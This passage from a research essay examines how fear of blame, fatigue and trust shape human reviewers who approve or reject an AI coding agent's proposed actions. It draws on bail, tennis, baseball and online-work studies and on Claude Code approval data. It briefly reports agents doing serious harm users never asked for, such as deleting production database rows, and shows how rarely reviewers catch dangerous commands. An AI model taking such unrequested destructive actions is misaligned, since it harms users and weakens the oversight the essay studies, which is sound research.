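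These findings suggest that adding an approval prompt increases the blame a person gets when an agent does harm. Turning the prompts off may not remove that blame. A developer who uses Claude Code's auto mode could have chosen manual approval, so people might blame them for a deletion they never saw. A company that sells agents could also benefit from prompts that its customers are too busy to read, if the prompts shift some of the blame from the company to the customers.

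None of these experiments included a person who stepped in and made things worse. They show that the option to intervene increases blame for failing to stop a harmful action, but not how that compares with the blame for stopping a harmless one.

### Do officials escape blame by following an algorithm?

Legal scholars have worried that judges will follow algorithms to protect themselves. If a judge releases someone despite a high risk score and that person commits a crime, critics can point to the score. If the score was low, the judge could blame the algorithm.

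Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), tested this with a story about a repeat drunk driver. A judge grants him probation, and he then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone, and others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. The judge's decision and its result were the same in every version, so only the advice could explain a difference in blame.

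In the first study, which combined two US samples, participants blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm (by 9% of the scale) or overruling it (by 6%) than for deciding alone. Blame did not differ significantly between following and overruling, or between advice from the algorithm and advice from the probation officer. In a third sample of 1,423 people, blame did not differ significantly whether the judge followed the algorithm, overruled it or decided alone.

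When the judge overruled the algorithm, participants who trusted experts most assigned the judge about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least. A reviewer may likewise get more blame for overruling an agent if their manager thinks highly of AI. There was also some evidence, which Ozer and colleagues warn is not very robust, that people saw following the algorithm as a failure to do the judge's job. One participant explained, "they hold the office".

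It is unclear why people penalized the radiologist but not the judge for overruling the algorithm. They may expect a judge to use personal judgment and a doctor to use the best available technology. A reviewer's job is to check the actions an AI agent proposes, which seems closer to the judge's role. If so, following the agent's proposal would give the reviewer little protection from blame. But an employer who introduced agents to speed up work may not see the reviewer's job that way.

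Ozer and colleagues tested only wrongful releases, because nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released.

### Which way blame pushes a reviewer

The direction depends on what the AI recommended and on how often people notice wrongful rejections. For example, suppose that overruling a correct AI increases blame by 30%, about as much as it increased findings of liability for the missed brain bleed. In the "old_results" example, the approval threshold stays at the correct 10% when blame is proportional to the losses, so we can add the penalty to that baseline.

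| Situation | w (wrongful rejection) | h (wrongful approval) | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for overruling an AI | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Agent proposes the deletion | 1.3 | 9 | 11.3% |
| Security tool warns against the deletion | 1 | 11.7 | 8.8% |
| Agent proposes it, but people notice only one wrongful rejection in ten | 0.13 | 9 | 5.9% |

The penalty for overruling the AI moves the threshold by only about a point on its own, towards approval if the agent's proposal counts as the recommendation and towards rejection if a security tool has given a warning. Failing to notice wrongful rejections has a much larger effect. If people notice every wrongful approval but fewer than about 77% of wrongful rejections, the reviewer leans towards rejection even though the agent recommended approval. Without the penalty, as in the experiments with the judge, any difference in how often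 people notice the two mistakes would be enough to make the reviewer favour one decision.

The medical experiments may be misleading about ordinary approval prompts because a doctor who rejects the AI's dose still treats the patient, who can get worse and sue, whereas people rarely notice when a reviewer wrongly refuses a deletion. The medical results apply better when refusing causes visible harm, for example if an agent proposes an urgent repair to a failing server and the reviewer rejects it. In that case, the penalty for overruling the AI would push the reviewer towards approval.

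The 30% penalty is only illustrative, because it comes from participants who read a short story about a harmed patient and gave individual verdicts without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Most real malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury, although lawyers negotiate with a jury's likely verdict in mind. A manager who investigates a lost folder doesn't face a jury but has to keep working with the developer.

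Tobia and colleagues point out another limit. Their experiment measured blame after harm had occurred, but a doctor also has to consider how likely each choice is to cause harm. If the doctor is almost certain that the AI's dose is wrong, rejecting it is safer for both the patient and the doctor.

Reviewers also respond to the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame others would give them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI removed unsafe options, leaving each person six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Participants could also reject every action. The last emergency always ended in a crash.

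Participants with only one action to choose from felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six, who did not differ from one another. A typical approval prompt also offers one action and the chance to refuse it. Participants could refuse too, but rarely did, probably because refusing would not have saved the drone. If reviewers also feel the decision is not really theirs, they may not expect the blame that Arnestad and colleagues' results suggest they would get. Fear of blame would then have little effect on their decisions, at least until they saw a colleague punished for approving something harmful.

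## How judges, umpires and workers decide when an algorithm advises or checks them

Jurors' verdicts on hypothetical doctors show how much blame people might get, but not how people decide when they expect to be blamed. Bail judges, sports officials and online workers have made decisions with their reputation or future pay at stake while an algorithm advised or checked them.

### Cover: bail judges in Kentucky

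Within 24 hours of an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer phones a judge and describes the case. The judge then decides within a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. The officer can also pass on a risk level from a checklist that predicts whether the defendant will be rearrested or miss a court date. The checklist assigns points, mostly for criminal history. A total of 0 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 13 is moderate and 14 to 24 is high.

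In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist used to predict risk stayed the same, and judges could overrule the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk". *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013 to test whether the recommendation itself changed judges' decisions.

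Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Lenient decisions, meaning those that required no money, rose by 15 percentage points more in the low- and moderate-risk cases, an increase of about 50% from a starting rate of 31%. This comparison works only if nothing else changed in June 2011 that affected the two groups differently. Frakes and Gruber used the same kind of comparison to study military hospitals, and it has the same weakness there.

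Albright's other comparison used only cases close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Defendants with scores of 13 and 14 pose nearly the same risk, but after the law took effect only those with 13 came with a recommendation. Judges were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the cut-off than just above it. Part of that gap had other causes, since defendants with a score of 14 were also labelled "high risk" and more of them had a previous felony conviction. Those differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points. Lenient bail went to 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so this is an increase of about 40% over their rate.

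The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have received new information along with the recommendation. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference of 9.9 points after the law and 7.9 points before it, which suggests that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the recommendation's effect at between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40%. That range reflects only uncertainty about which judges knew the risk level. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, because Albright had less than three months of cases from before the law.

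In some simple cases, the defendant faced only a misdemeanour charge (a minor offence) and had no risk factors, so the risk level could hardly have given the judge any new information. The share of lenient decisions in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

If recommendations worked only by informing judges, they should have made no difference to judges who already knew the risk. Albright argues that they instead reduced judges' liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature that wrote it. McLaughlin and Spiess model the same incentive as an extra loss for deviating rather than a smaller loss for complying. If a company rule recommended deleting folders like "old_results" and halved a reviewer's expected blame for a wrongful approval from 10 to 5, the approval threshold would rise from 5% to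 about 7%.

Some judges may have complied for other reasons, such as wanting to do what the legislature asked or concluding from the law that money bail had become excessive. Overruling the recommendation also required them to give a reason, a small but fixed burden like the penalty for rejecting a proposal in a workplace that counts rejections. Albright's data record judges' decisions but not their reasons. Albright's explanation has also become more cautious over time. The March 2024 version put the effect on marginal cases at 50% and referred to "reputational cover". The current abstract gives 30–40% and says only that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which would include the effort of explaining an override.

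If judges want cover from blame, they should want it most when the public is watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, they were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or were rearrested changed little. This result is consistent with judges wanting cover but doesn't prove it, because fear of a scandal might have led them to detain more people even without an algorithm.

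An earlier analysis of the same Kentucky reform by the American Constitution Society (2018) found little or no effect on incarceration there or in Virginia, and large differences between judges in how closely they followed the recommendations. Albright, however, measured the terms of bail. Some defendants who have to post money can do so and go home, so a recommendation can change many decisions without changing the jail population much.

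This kind of cover probably depends on who made the recommendation. Kentucky's judges could point to a state law, but a developer who approves a bad deletion can point only to the agent that asked for it. A company rule, such as approving any deletion that has a backup, would be much closer to the Kentucky law, whose main feature was that somebody else chose the threshold. Judges had been lenient in 32% of cases before the reform, but the legislature set the cut-off so that 90% came with a recommendation of leniency. An employer who writes such a rule is also choosing a threshold, and should base it on the losses from each kind of mistake, not on how often reviewers already approve.

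### Exposure: tennis officials and Hawk-Eye

In tennis, the algorithm checks calls only after officials have made them. Line judges call a ball "in" or "out", and since 2006 players at many tournaments have been able to challenge the call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, then shows on a large screen where the ball landed, which upholds or overturns the officials' call in front of the crowd. Players get two or three challenges per set and keep any that succeed.

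*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compared officials' original calls in 109 men's matches played before players could challenge calls with those in 589 matches played afterwards. Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed in the earlier matches, so the researchers could measure mistakes in both periods, including those nobody challenged.

Officials started calling more close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. That drop could easily be due to chance on its own, but mistaken "out" calls also fell by 7.7 points among balls that landed 20 to 40 mm inside the line, where the evidence is stronger.

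Almog and colleagues think officials were trying to avoid the reversals that cause more trouble. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the ball was out and the point is normally over. An "out" call stops the rally, so if Hawk-Eye overturns it, the chair umpire must decide whether the player facing the shot could have returned it, and then either award the point or order a replay. The players can dispute that decision too.

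The chance of being caught would instead have pushed officials towards calling "out". Among balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. Fear of reversal would therefore favour "in" only if officials found an overturned "out" call more than about 1.6 times as unpleasant as an overturned "in" call. This is plausible, but nobody measured how officials felt.

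The officials' behaviour during matches somewhat supports the idea that they were reacting to reversals. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "in" call, officials became less likely to call later close balls in, and after it overturned an "out" call, they became more likely to. The second response was larger, by 8.9 points for each additional reversal. Officials also adjusted more after a reversal than after a challenge that upheld their call, so the reversal itself seems to matter. However, players choose which calls to challenge, and they may challenge more often when the officials are already calling poorly.

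Despite the new mistakes, officials were not clearly less accurate overall. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges than without, a difference that could be due to chance. There was no sign that they paid less attention because they relied on Hawk-Eye to catch their mistakes. But on the hardest calls, serves landing within 20 mm of the line, their error rate was 7.3 percentage points higher with challenges.

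The shift may even have corrected an existing bias toward calling balls out, so pressure that changes how officials decide does not necessarily make their decisions less accurate. Before challenges were introduced, officials called only 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line "in", compared with 49.0% afterwards. In that earlier period they misjudged about a third of these close balls overall, but only a quarter of the ones that were out, so mistaken "out" calls must have been more common than mistaken "in" calls.

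Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. After challenges, 9.0 of every 100 calls on balls within 100 mm of the line were still wrong, but the figure would have been 10.2 if officials had made the same mistakes as before. However, Almog and colleagues calculate that if an uncorrected "in" mistake does more than about four times as much harm as an uncorrected "out" mistake, the officials' response made the system less valuable than if they had not changed their calls. With the folder's stakes of nine to one, an employer whose checks pushed reviewers towards approval in the same proportions could see fewer mistakes but larger losses.

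### How far to trust a before-and-after comparison

Tournaments were not randomly assigned to use Hawk-Eye challenges. Only seven tournament editions in the study lacked them, and those came before nearly all the others, so other changes in professional tennis around the same time could have affected the results. The researchers also did not know which officials worked at each match, so they could not follow them over time.

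The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations. The balls landed at similar distances from the line and travelled at similar speeds in both periods. A leading official from the time told them that training and assessment had not changed substantially and that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. But when the researchers compared only tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the overall shift towards "in" shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. This sample was much smaller, so the result weakens the evidence but does not contradict it.

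The study also cannot show whether officials cared that the reviewer was an algorithm. Television viewers could already see officials' mistakes in Hawk-Eye replays before 2006. Once players could challenge calls that year, a mistake could be reversed immediately, in public, with consequences for the match. A fast enough panel of human reviewers might have had the same effect.

### Baseball's new challenge system

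Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter does not swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone (a strike) or missed it (a ball). The batter, pitcher or catcher can now challenge that call, and a camera system makes the final decision. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. In April, Front Office Sports (2026) reported on a game in which players challenged eight of one umpire's calls and the system overturned six, and it quoted one of the managers as saying that "everybody sees it."

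Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, studied 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026. They measured where umpires drew the edge of the strike zone and, separately, how sharply umpires distinguished pitches on either side of it. These measures roughly correspond to response bias and sensitivity. In 2026 the edge moved inwards by more than earlier trends would predict, so umpires called fewer strikes on pitches near it. How sharply they distinguished pitches stayed on its existing trend.

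As a result, mistaken strike calls fell much more than mistaken ball calls. For the most common type of fastball, umpires called strikes on an average of 41.9% of pitches just outside the zone in earlier seasons, but on 25.0% in 2026. Their rate of mistaken ball calls just inside the zone stayed at about 15%. For changeups, a slower pitch, the rate of mistaken strikes halved, but the rate of mistaken balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

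The league also redefined the strike zone in 2026, and umpires learning the new zone would have moved towards it even without fear of being overturned. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the new zone and adjusted for the old definitions, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two explanations.

Challenge results are another reason to doubt that reversals explain most of the shift. At one point in the season, catchers and pitchers had won 1,395 challenges and batters had won 978, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026). Catchers and pitchers want strikes, so most overturned calls were pitches wrongly called balls. Umpires trying to avoid those mistakes would have called more strikes, but they called fewer. The comparison isn't decisive, since umpires may have tightened the zone before the season and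 then had calls overturned because they tightened it too much.

Individual reversals did have a brief effect. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire tended to call a slightly wider zone at the same edge for the rest of the game. After it changed a strike to a ball, the zone narrowed, but this change was not statistically significant. Neither effect was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game. Almog and colleagues also cite Michopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that unequal pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within a game.

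Challenges may also have reduced favouritism. Umpires had generally given a smaller strike zone to batters with many All-Star selections, which made them harder to strike out. That advantage narrowed in 2026. A reviewer who tends to approve whatever a senior colleague's agent proposes might likewise become less deferential if someone checked the approvals.

Exposure would probably affect reviewers of AI actions differently from tennis officials, because the mistakes that are hard to reverse are different. An "out" call stops a rally, much as a rejection stops an AI's action. The rally cannot resume if the call was wrong, but a developer who wrongly refuses to let an AI delete "old_results" can usually delete it later. A wrongful approval cannot be undone without a backup. If reviewers avoid the mistake that is harder to correct, as the tennis officials seem to have done, they will reject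 more.

An employer would also find it harder to expose both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. Hawk-Eye records every ball, whatever the officials call, but an employer would mostly see the outcomes of approved actions, a problem known as selective labels. Audits would therefore catch mainly wrongful approvals, which would add to the pressure to reject.

### Being seen to rely on AI

People may worry about looking dependent on AI even if nobody blames them for a particular mistake. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 US freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort images into categories. The workers gave an initial answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. They earned $10 for about half an hour's work, and an HR specialist's evaluations would help decide which 30% were invited back at double the pay.

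For one group, the specialist would see only how many of the worker's final answers were correct. For another, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurately they would do the same AI-assisted job again, so they had no official reason to hide their use of the AI.

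Workers switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases when their reliance on it was visible, compared with 30.5% when their reliance was private. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They were also no better at choosing when to switch, and they rejected more good advice.

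Reassuring workers did not help. Almog told a third group that the specialist knew all the workers had been carefully screened and had good records on Upwork. This group still relied on the AI less, and performed worse, than the workers whose reliance was private.

Workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves more than looking lazy or unskilled. After the task, they chose whether Almog's public feedback on their Upwork profile would emphasise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. The share choosing confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal whether they had used the AI more than average.

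Their fear was realistic. In a second job, Almog asked returning workers to rate one another and gave them a financial reason to favour whoever would be most accurate. They still marked people down for using AI. Switching to the AI's answer three more times lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong. A worker who cared only about these ratings would switch only if doing so raised the chance of being right by more than about a third, and so would reject a lot of useful advice.

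People also used AI less when they knew someone would review their use of it, even though that use had no direct effect on their pay. In a companion experiment, Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, paid 220 people to do a similar task and then join a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus for accuracy. Half of them knew that the caller, whom they would not meet again, would also compare their use of the AI with the average. They used the AI 4.5 percentage points less than the other half and were 2.7 points less accurate. The effect could be larger among people who declined the video call, because those who agreed may have been less self-conscious than most.

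In both experiments, people sorted images, and switching to the AI's answer meant publicly changing their minds. A reviewer who approves a command usually has not given a different answer first, so approving may feel less like an admission of weakness. But the reviewer's job is to check the AI, and a reviewer who approves everything may appear not to be doing it.

### Which way the pressures push

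Across the studies, people moved towards an algorithm's advice, away from it, or towards whichever mistake was less trouble to correct. These differences are easier to understand given what the people watching them could see.

| Decision makers | Who watches | What comes to light | Which way decisions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail judges | The public, especially after a crime | Wrongful releases, but not wrongful detentions | Towards the recommended leniency |
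| Tennis officials | Players, the crowd and television viewers | Both mistakes, but an overturned "out" call can cause a second dispute | Towards "in" |
| Baseball umpires | Players, the crowd and television viewers | Both mistakes, if a player challenges the call | Towards the new automated zone, with fewer mistaken strikes |
| Online workers | An evaluator who can help them get more work | Overall accuracy and how often they followed the AI, but not individual mistakes | Away from the AI's advice |

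The findings on judges and online workers seem to conflict most directly, since both groups received an algorithm's recommendations, but the two groups were evaluated differently. A judge's critics start with one terrible outcome and ask who was responsible, and the judge can point to the recommendation. The workers' evaluator saw only totals, so following the AI could not excuse any particular wrong answer, but it could suggest that the worker had little to contribute.

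A reviewer of AI actions could face both situations in the same job. An approval that followed company policy is easy to defend after an incident, which encourages the reviewer to approve when a policy recommends it. But a record of approving 99% of proposals may look like negligence at an annual appraisal, even if 99% were harmless, which encourages the reviewer to reject something now and then.

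We can add the second prospect to the threshold formula by supposing that each approval costs the reviewer a fixed amount of reputation, e. Leaving other blame aside, the reviewer then approves when:

p ≤ (W − e) / (W + H)

With the folder's stakes, an e of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 10% to 5%. An e of 1 lowers it to zero, so the reviewer gains nothing by approving even a deletion that is certain to be harmless. Reviewers who want to look vigilant would also have a reason to choose their rejections badly. They could improve their figures by refusing trivial requests, which does little harm and is less likely to start an argument with the team than refusing important ones.

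Telling managers to ignore approval rates may not be enough to prevent this, because Almog's workers held back even though their evaluator had been told to consider only accuracy. Keeping the figure private did make a difference. An employer could hide individual approval rates from whoever decides on pay and promotion, but that person could not then distinguish a reviewer who checks every proposal from one who approves them all without looking.

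## Telling fear of blame from caution, trust and fatigue

A reviewer may approve 99% of an agent's proposals because they fear blame for delays, because the agent is reliable, or because they are tired and have stopped reading the prompts. An employer needs to know which, because a promise not to punish delays won't help a tired reviewer.

Five causes other than fear of blame can make a reviewer's decisions lopsided, and two of them are good reasons to favour one answer. One is unequal stakes, as with "old_results". The other is trust that the agent has earned. If only one in 100 of its deletions is harmful, a reviewer who rejects deletions only when the chance of harm is above 10% should approve almost all of them.

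Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* describes research in which 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time. That figure alone does not prove bias, because people who sensibly rely on a good system will also accept some of its mistakes, and they are biased only if they rely on it more than its record justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount a machine's output after seeing it make a mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people do this even when the machine outperforms humans overall.

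Approval fatigue is Anthropic's term for what happens when people have clicked "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

| Cause | Which way decisions lean | What should change them |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal stakes | Away from the more harmful mistake | A backup, or anything else that changes the harm |
| Justified trust | Towards approval | New evidence about how often the agent is right |
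| Automation bias | Towards whatever the machine recommends | Believing that a person made the same recommendation |
| Algorithm aversion | Against whatever the machine recommends | Not having seen the machine make a mistake |
| Approval fatigue | Usually towards approval | Fewer prompts, or a break |
| Fear of blame | Away from the mistake that brings more blame | A change in who answers for which mistake |

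Only fear of blame predicts that a reviewer's lean toward approving or rejecting will shift when blame changes and the reviewer's information does not. In practice, it is hard to change blame without also changing what reviewers know. Reviewers who learn that they must answer for lost files may conclude that lost files matter more than they had thought. Learning this may also make tired reviewers start reading again, although that should improve their sensitivity as well as change their lean.

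### Separating response bias from sensitivity

Signal detection theory can separate the two if we know how often a reviewer rejects harmful proposals and how often they reject harmless ones. Suppose each proposal gives the reviewer an impression of danger, expressed as a number. These numbers form a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless proposals and on 2 for harmful ones. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so statisticians call this the equal-variance model. The distance between the centres, 2, is the reviewer's sensitivity.

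The reviewer rejects every proposal whose number is above a cut-off. A neutral reviewer sets it at 1, halfway between the two centres. This is one standard deviation below the centre of the bell curve for harmful proposals and one above the centre of the curve for harmless ones, so the neutral reviewer rejects 84% of harmful proposals and 16% of harmless ones. Of the other two reviewers in this table, one sets the cut-off half a standard deviation lower and the other sets it half a standard deviation higher. The losses assume the folder's stakes of nine to one.

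| Reviewer | Cut-off | Harmful proposals rejected | Harmless proposals rejected | Loss per 1,000 proposals if 10% are harmful | Loss per 1,000 if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-leaning | 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 338 | 311 |
| Neutral | 1 | 84% | 16% | 286 | 171 |
| Approval-leaning | 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 338 | 94 |

An employer would work backwards from the percentages, first converting each to a z-score, a distance in standard deviations. For the rejection-leaning reviewer, 93% converts to 1.5 and 31% to −0.5. Sensitivity is the difference between the two z-scores, which is 2. Response bias is their average with the sign reversed, which is −0.5, and the minus sign indicates a lean towards rejection. All three reviewers have a sensitivity of 2 and differ only in response bias.

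The calculation needs the rejection rates for both harmful and harmless proposals. A reviewer who rejects 69% of harmful proposals and 31% of harmless ones leans toward neither approval nor rejection, but has a sensitivity of only 1. An employer who tested people only with harmful proposals could not tell this reviewer from the approval-leaning one.

The best lean depends on how often the agent proposes something harmful. Of the three reviewers, the neutral one does best when one proposal in ten is harmful, and the approval-leaning one does best when one in 100 is. At the lower rate, an even stronger lean toward approval would do better. The best cut-off for a reviewer with this sensitivity is then about 2.2, which lets through 58% of harmful proposals. A policy that misses most harmful proposals can therefore be right for a reviewer who has a reliable agent and limited ability to tell harmful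 proposals from safe ones.

Even an exact measurement of the lean is not enough to identify its cause. If one proposal in ten is harmful, the rejection-leaning reviewer rejects any proposal with more than about a 4% chance of being harmful. That threshold is correct for someone who thinks wrongly deleting the folder does about 24 times as much harm as wrongly keeping it. Someone who accepts the nine-to-one stakes would have the same threshold if they expected blame of about 15 for a wrongful approval, on the scale where the two harms are 9 and 1. A third person, with no fear of blame and the 10% threshold that is correct for those stakes, would reject the same proposals if they distrusted the agent enough to believe that 23% of its proposals were harmful.

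The equal-variance model may also be wrong. Some harmful commands are blatant and others subtle, so reviewers' impressions of them probably vary more than their impressions of harmless ones. If so, a reviewer who has only moved their cut-off can appear to have gained or lost sensitivity.

### Claude Code's 97% approval rate

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, but probably not because they fear blame. They approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), compared with the company's earlier figure of 93%. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

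Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

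Blame does not explain these figures well. People who use Claude Code on their own computers lose their own files if they approve the wrong command, and usually have nobody else to answer to. Employees may have to explain a lost database, but fear of having to do so would make them refuse more often. Pressure to work quickly could lead employees or paid testers to approve more often, but to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, that pressure would have to grow during the session, whereas fatigue predicts the fall without any further assumption.

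Growing trust might predict it too. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester could reasonably expect the next one to be harmless and read it less carefully. A break would help separate trust from fatigue, because it should restore a tired tester's attention without changing what they have learned about the agent. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

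Users reject 39% of plans, so they seem quite willing to refuse an agent when it shows them one, which is evidence against general deference to AI. But a user who rejects a plan may only want the work done differently, so this rate doesn't measure the same kind of disagreement as the 3% of prompts that users reject.

Many users also avoid some or all prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some or all shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. This is consistent with fatigue. It also makes justified trust a less complete explanation of the 97%, because users have presumably exempted many of the commands they trust most, so the commands they are still asked to approve should be riskier than average.

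The 13.6% figure is a poor guide to how carefully people protect their own work, because the testers had none of their own files at stake. But some real users do let serious harm through. Anthropic used an AI model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the rate was 2.4%, though users who choose manual approval may be doing different work.

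Anthropic, which was arguing for replacing manual approval, did not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity. If they also refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, they could not tell harmful prompts from harmless ones at all. If they refused only 0.1%, their sensitivity was about 2, as good as that of the three reviewers in the table, and they leaned very strongly towards approval. The decline during a session could be a loss of sensitivity, a growing lean towards approval, or both.

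### Lopsided decisions without a change in blame

Even having to type a number can make people start to favour one answer. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant saw ten tables and marked the AI's figure for each as correct or incorrect. Half also had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

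Participants who had to type corrections accepted more of the AI's figures, both right and wrong, so their response bias shifted without any threat of blame. They were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent. Having to type a correction acts as a small fixed penalty for rejecting, as does having to type a comment to keep Claude Code working after answering No.

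The experiment found little sign of algorithm aversion. For half the participants, the AI's first three figures were all wrong, but this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the next seven. Some may not have noticed the mistakes. Participants caught 82% of mistakes such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference either.

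People's existing opinions of AI mattered more. Among about 1,200 participants surveyed a week earlier, those with more negative views of AI corrected more of its figures and were more accurate. However, four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong, so a tendency to reject figures helped. The same tendency could make people less accurate when reviewing an agent that is right 97% of the time.

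Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested automation bias more directly by changing only whether a proposed grade was said to come from a colleague or an AI. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could easily work out the fair grade. The proposed grade was too harsh in one version, where the student deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where the student deserved 2.

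When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were 22% further from the fair one if they believed an AI had proposed it. When the proposed grade was too lenient, believing this made no significant difference. A general tendency to defer to machines would have affected both cases. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people read strictness in an AI as competence. The study's evidence for this is weak. Teachers' ratings of the grader's ability seemed to explain much of the effect, but they gave those ratings after they had chosen a grade. They also rated the human grader as more able on average, even when the grade was harsh.

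Teachers were also more likely to let harsh grades stand when they saw the AI as responsible for them. The exercise was part of a survey and no real student would receive the grade, so the teachers had no obvious need to shield themselves from blame, although their behavior resembles that. Likewise, reviewers who accept a security tool's warnings too readily may do so because its strictness impresses them, not because they are afraid to overrule it.

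Evaluators also leaned towards rejection in a field experiment with real proposals. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social projects. Some evaluators worked alone. Others saw a recommendation from GPT-4, an AI model, to pass or fail each entry, with or without a written reason. Evaluators who saw the AI's recommendation were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those who worked alone. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI 12 points more often if it gave a reason.

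In the team's later paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), evaluators with AI help made better decisions than those without it, so some of their trust in the AI was justified. But when the AI also gave written reasons, evaluators followed it more without making better decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports a less favourable result from the latest version of the research. Recommendations alone improved decisions, but adding reasons led evaluators to reject many more entries that an expert panel thought should advance. This looks like automation bias, since evaluators seem to have accepted a persuasive explanation instead of checking it.

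A written reason also gives evaluators something to show anyone who complains, so a wish to avoid blame may have contributed. The experiment could not test this because it varied what evaluators saw but not what they were held accountable for.

### An experiment that would isolate blame

To isolate fear of blame, researchers would give all reviewers the same proposals and information, but randomly assign which mistakes each reviewer must answer for, perhaps by explaining them to a manager. One group would answer for wrongful approvals, a second for wrongful rejections, a third for both, and a fourth for neither. Before the reviews, researchers would run every proposal on a copy of the system to find out which were harmful.

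The researchers would also have to keep reviewers from inferring anything about the harm or the agent from what they are blamed for. Reviewers who had to answer for deletions might decide that deletions were especially harmful, so the researchers could tell every group that each wrongly deleted folder takes $9 from a charity and each wrongly kept one takes $1. Reviewers should also know that a lottery chose their group, so that nobody takes the assignment as a hint about the agent.

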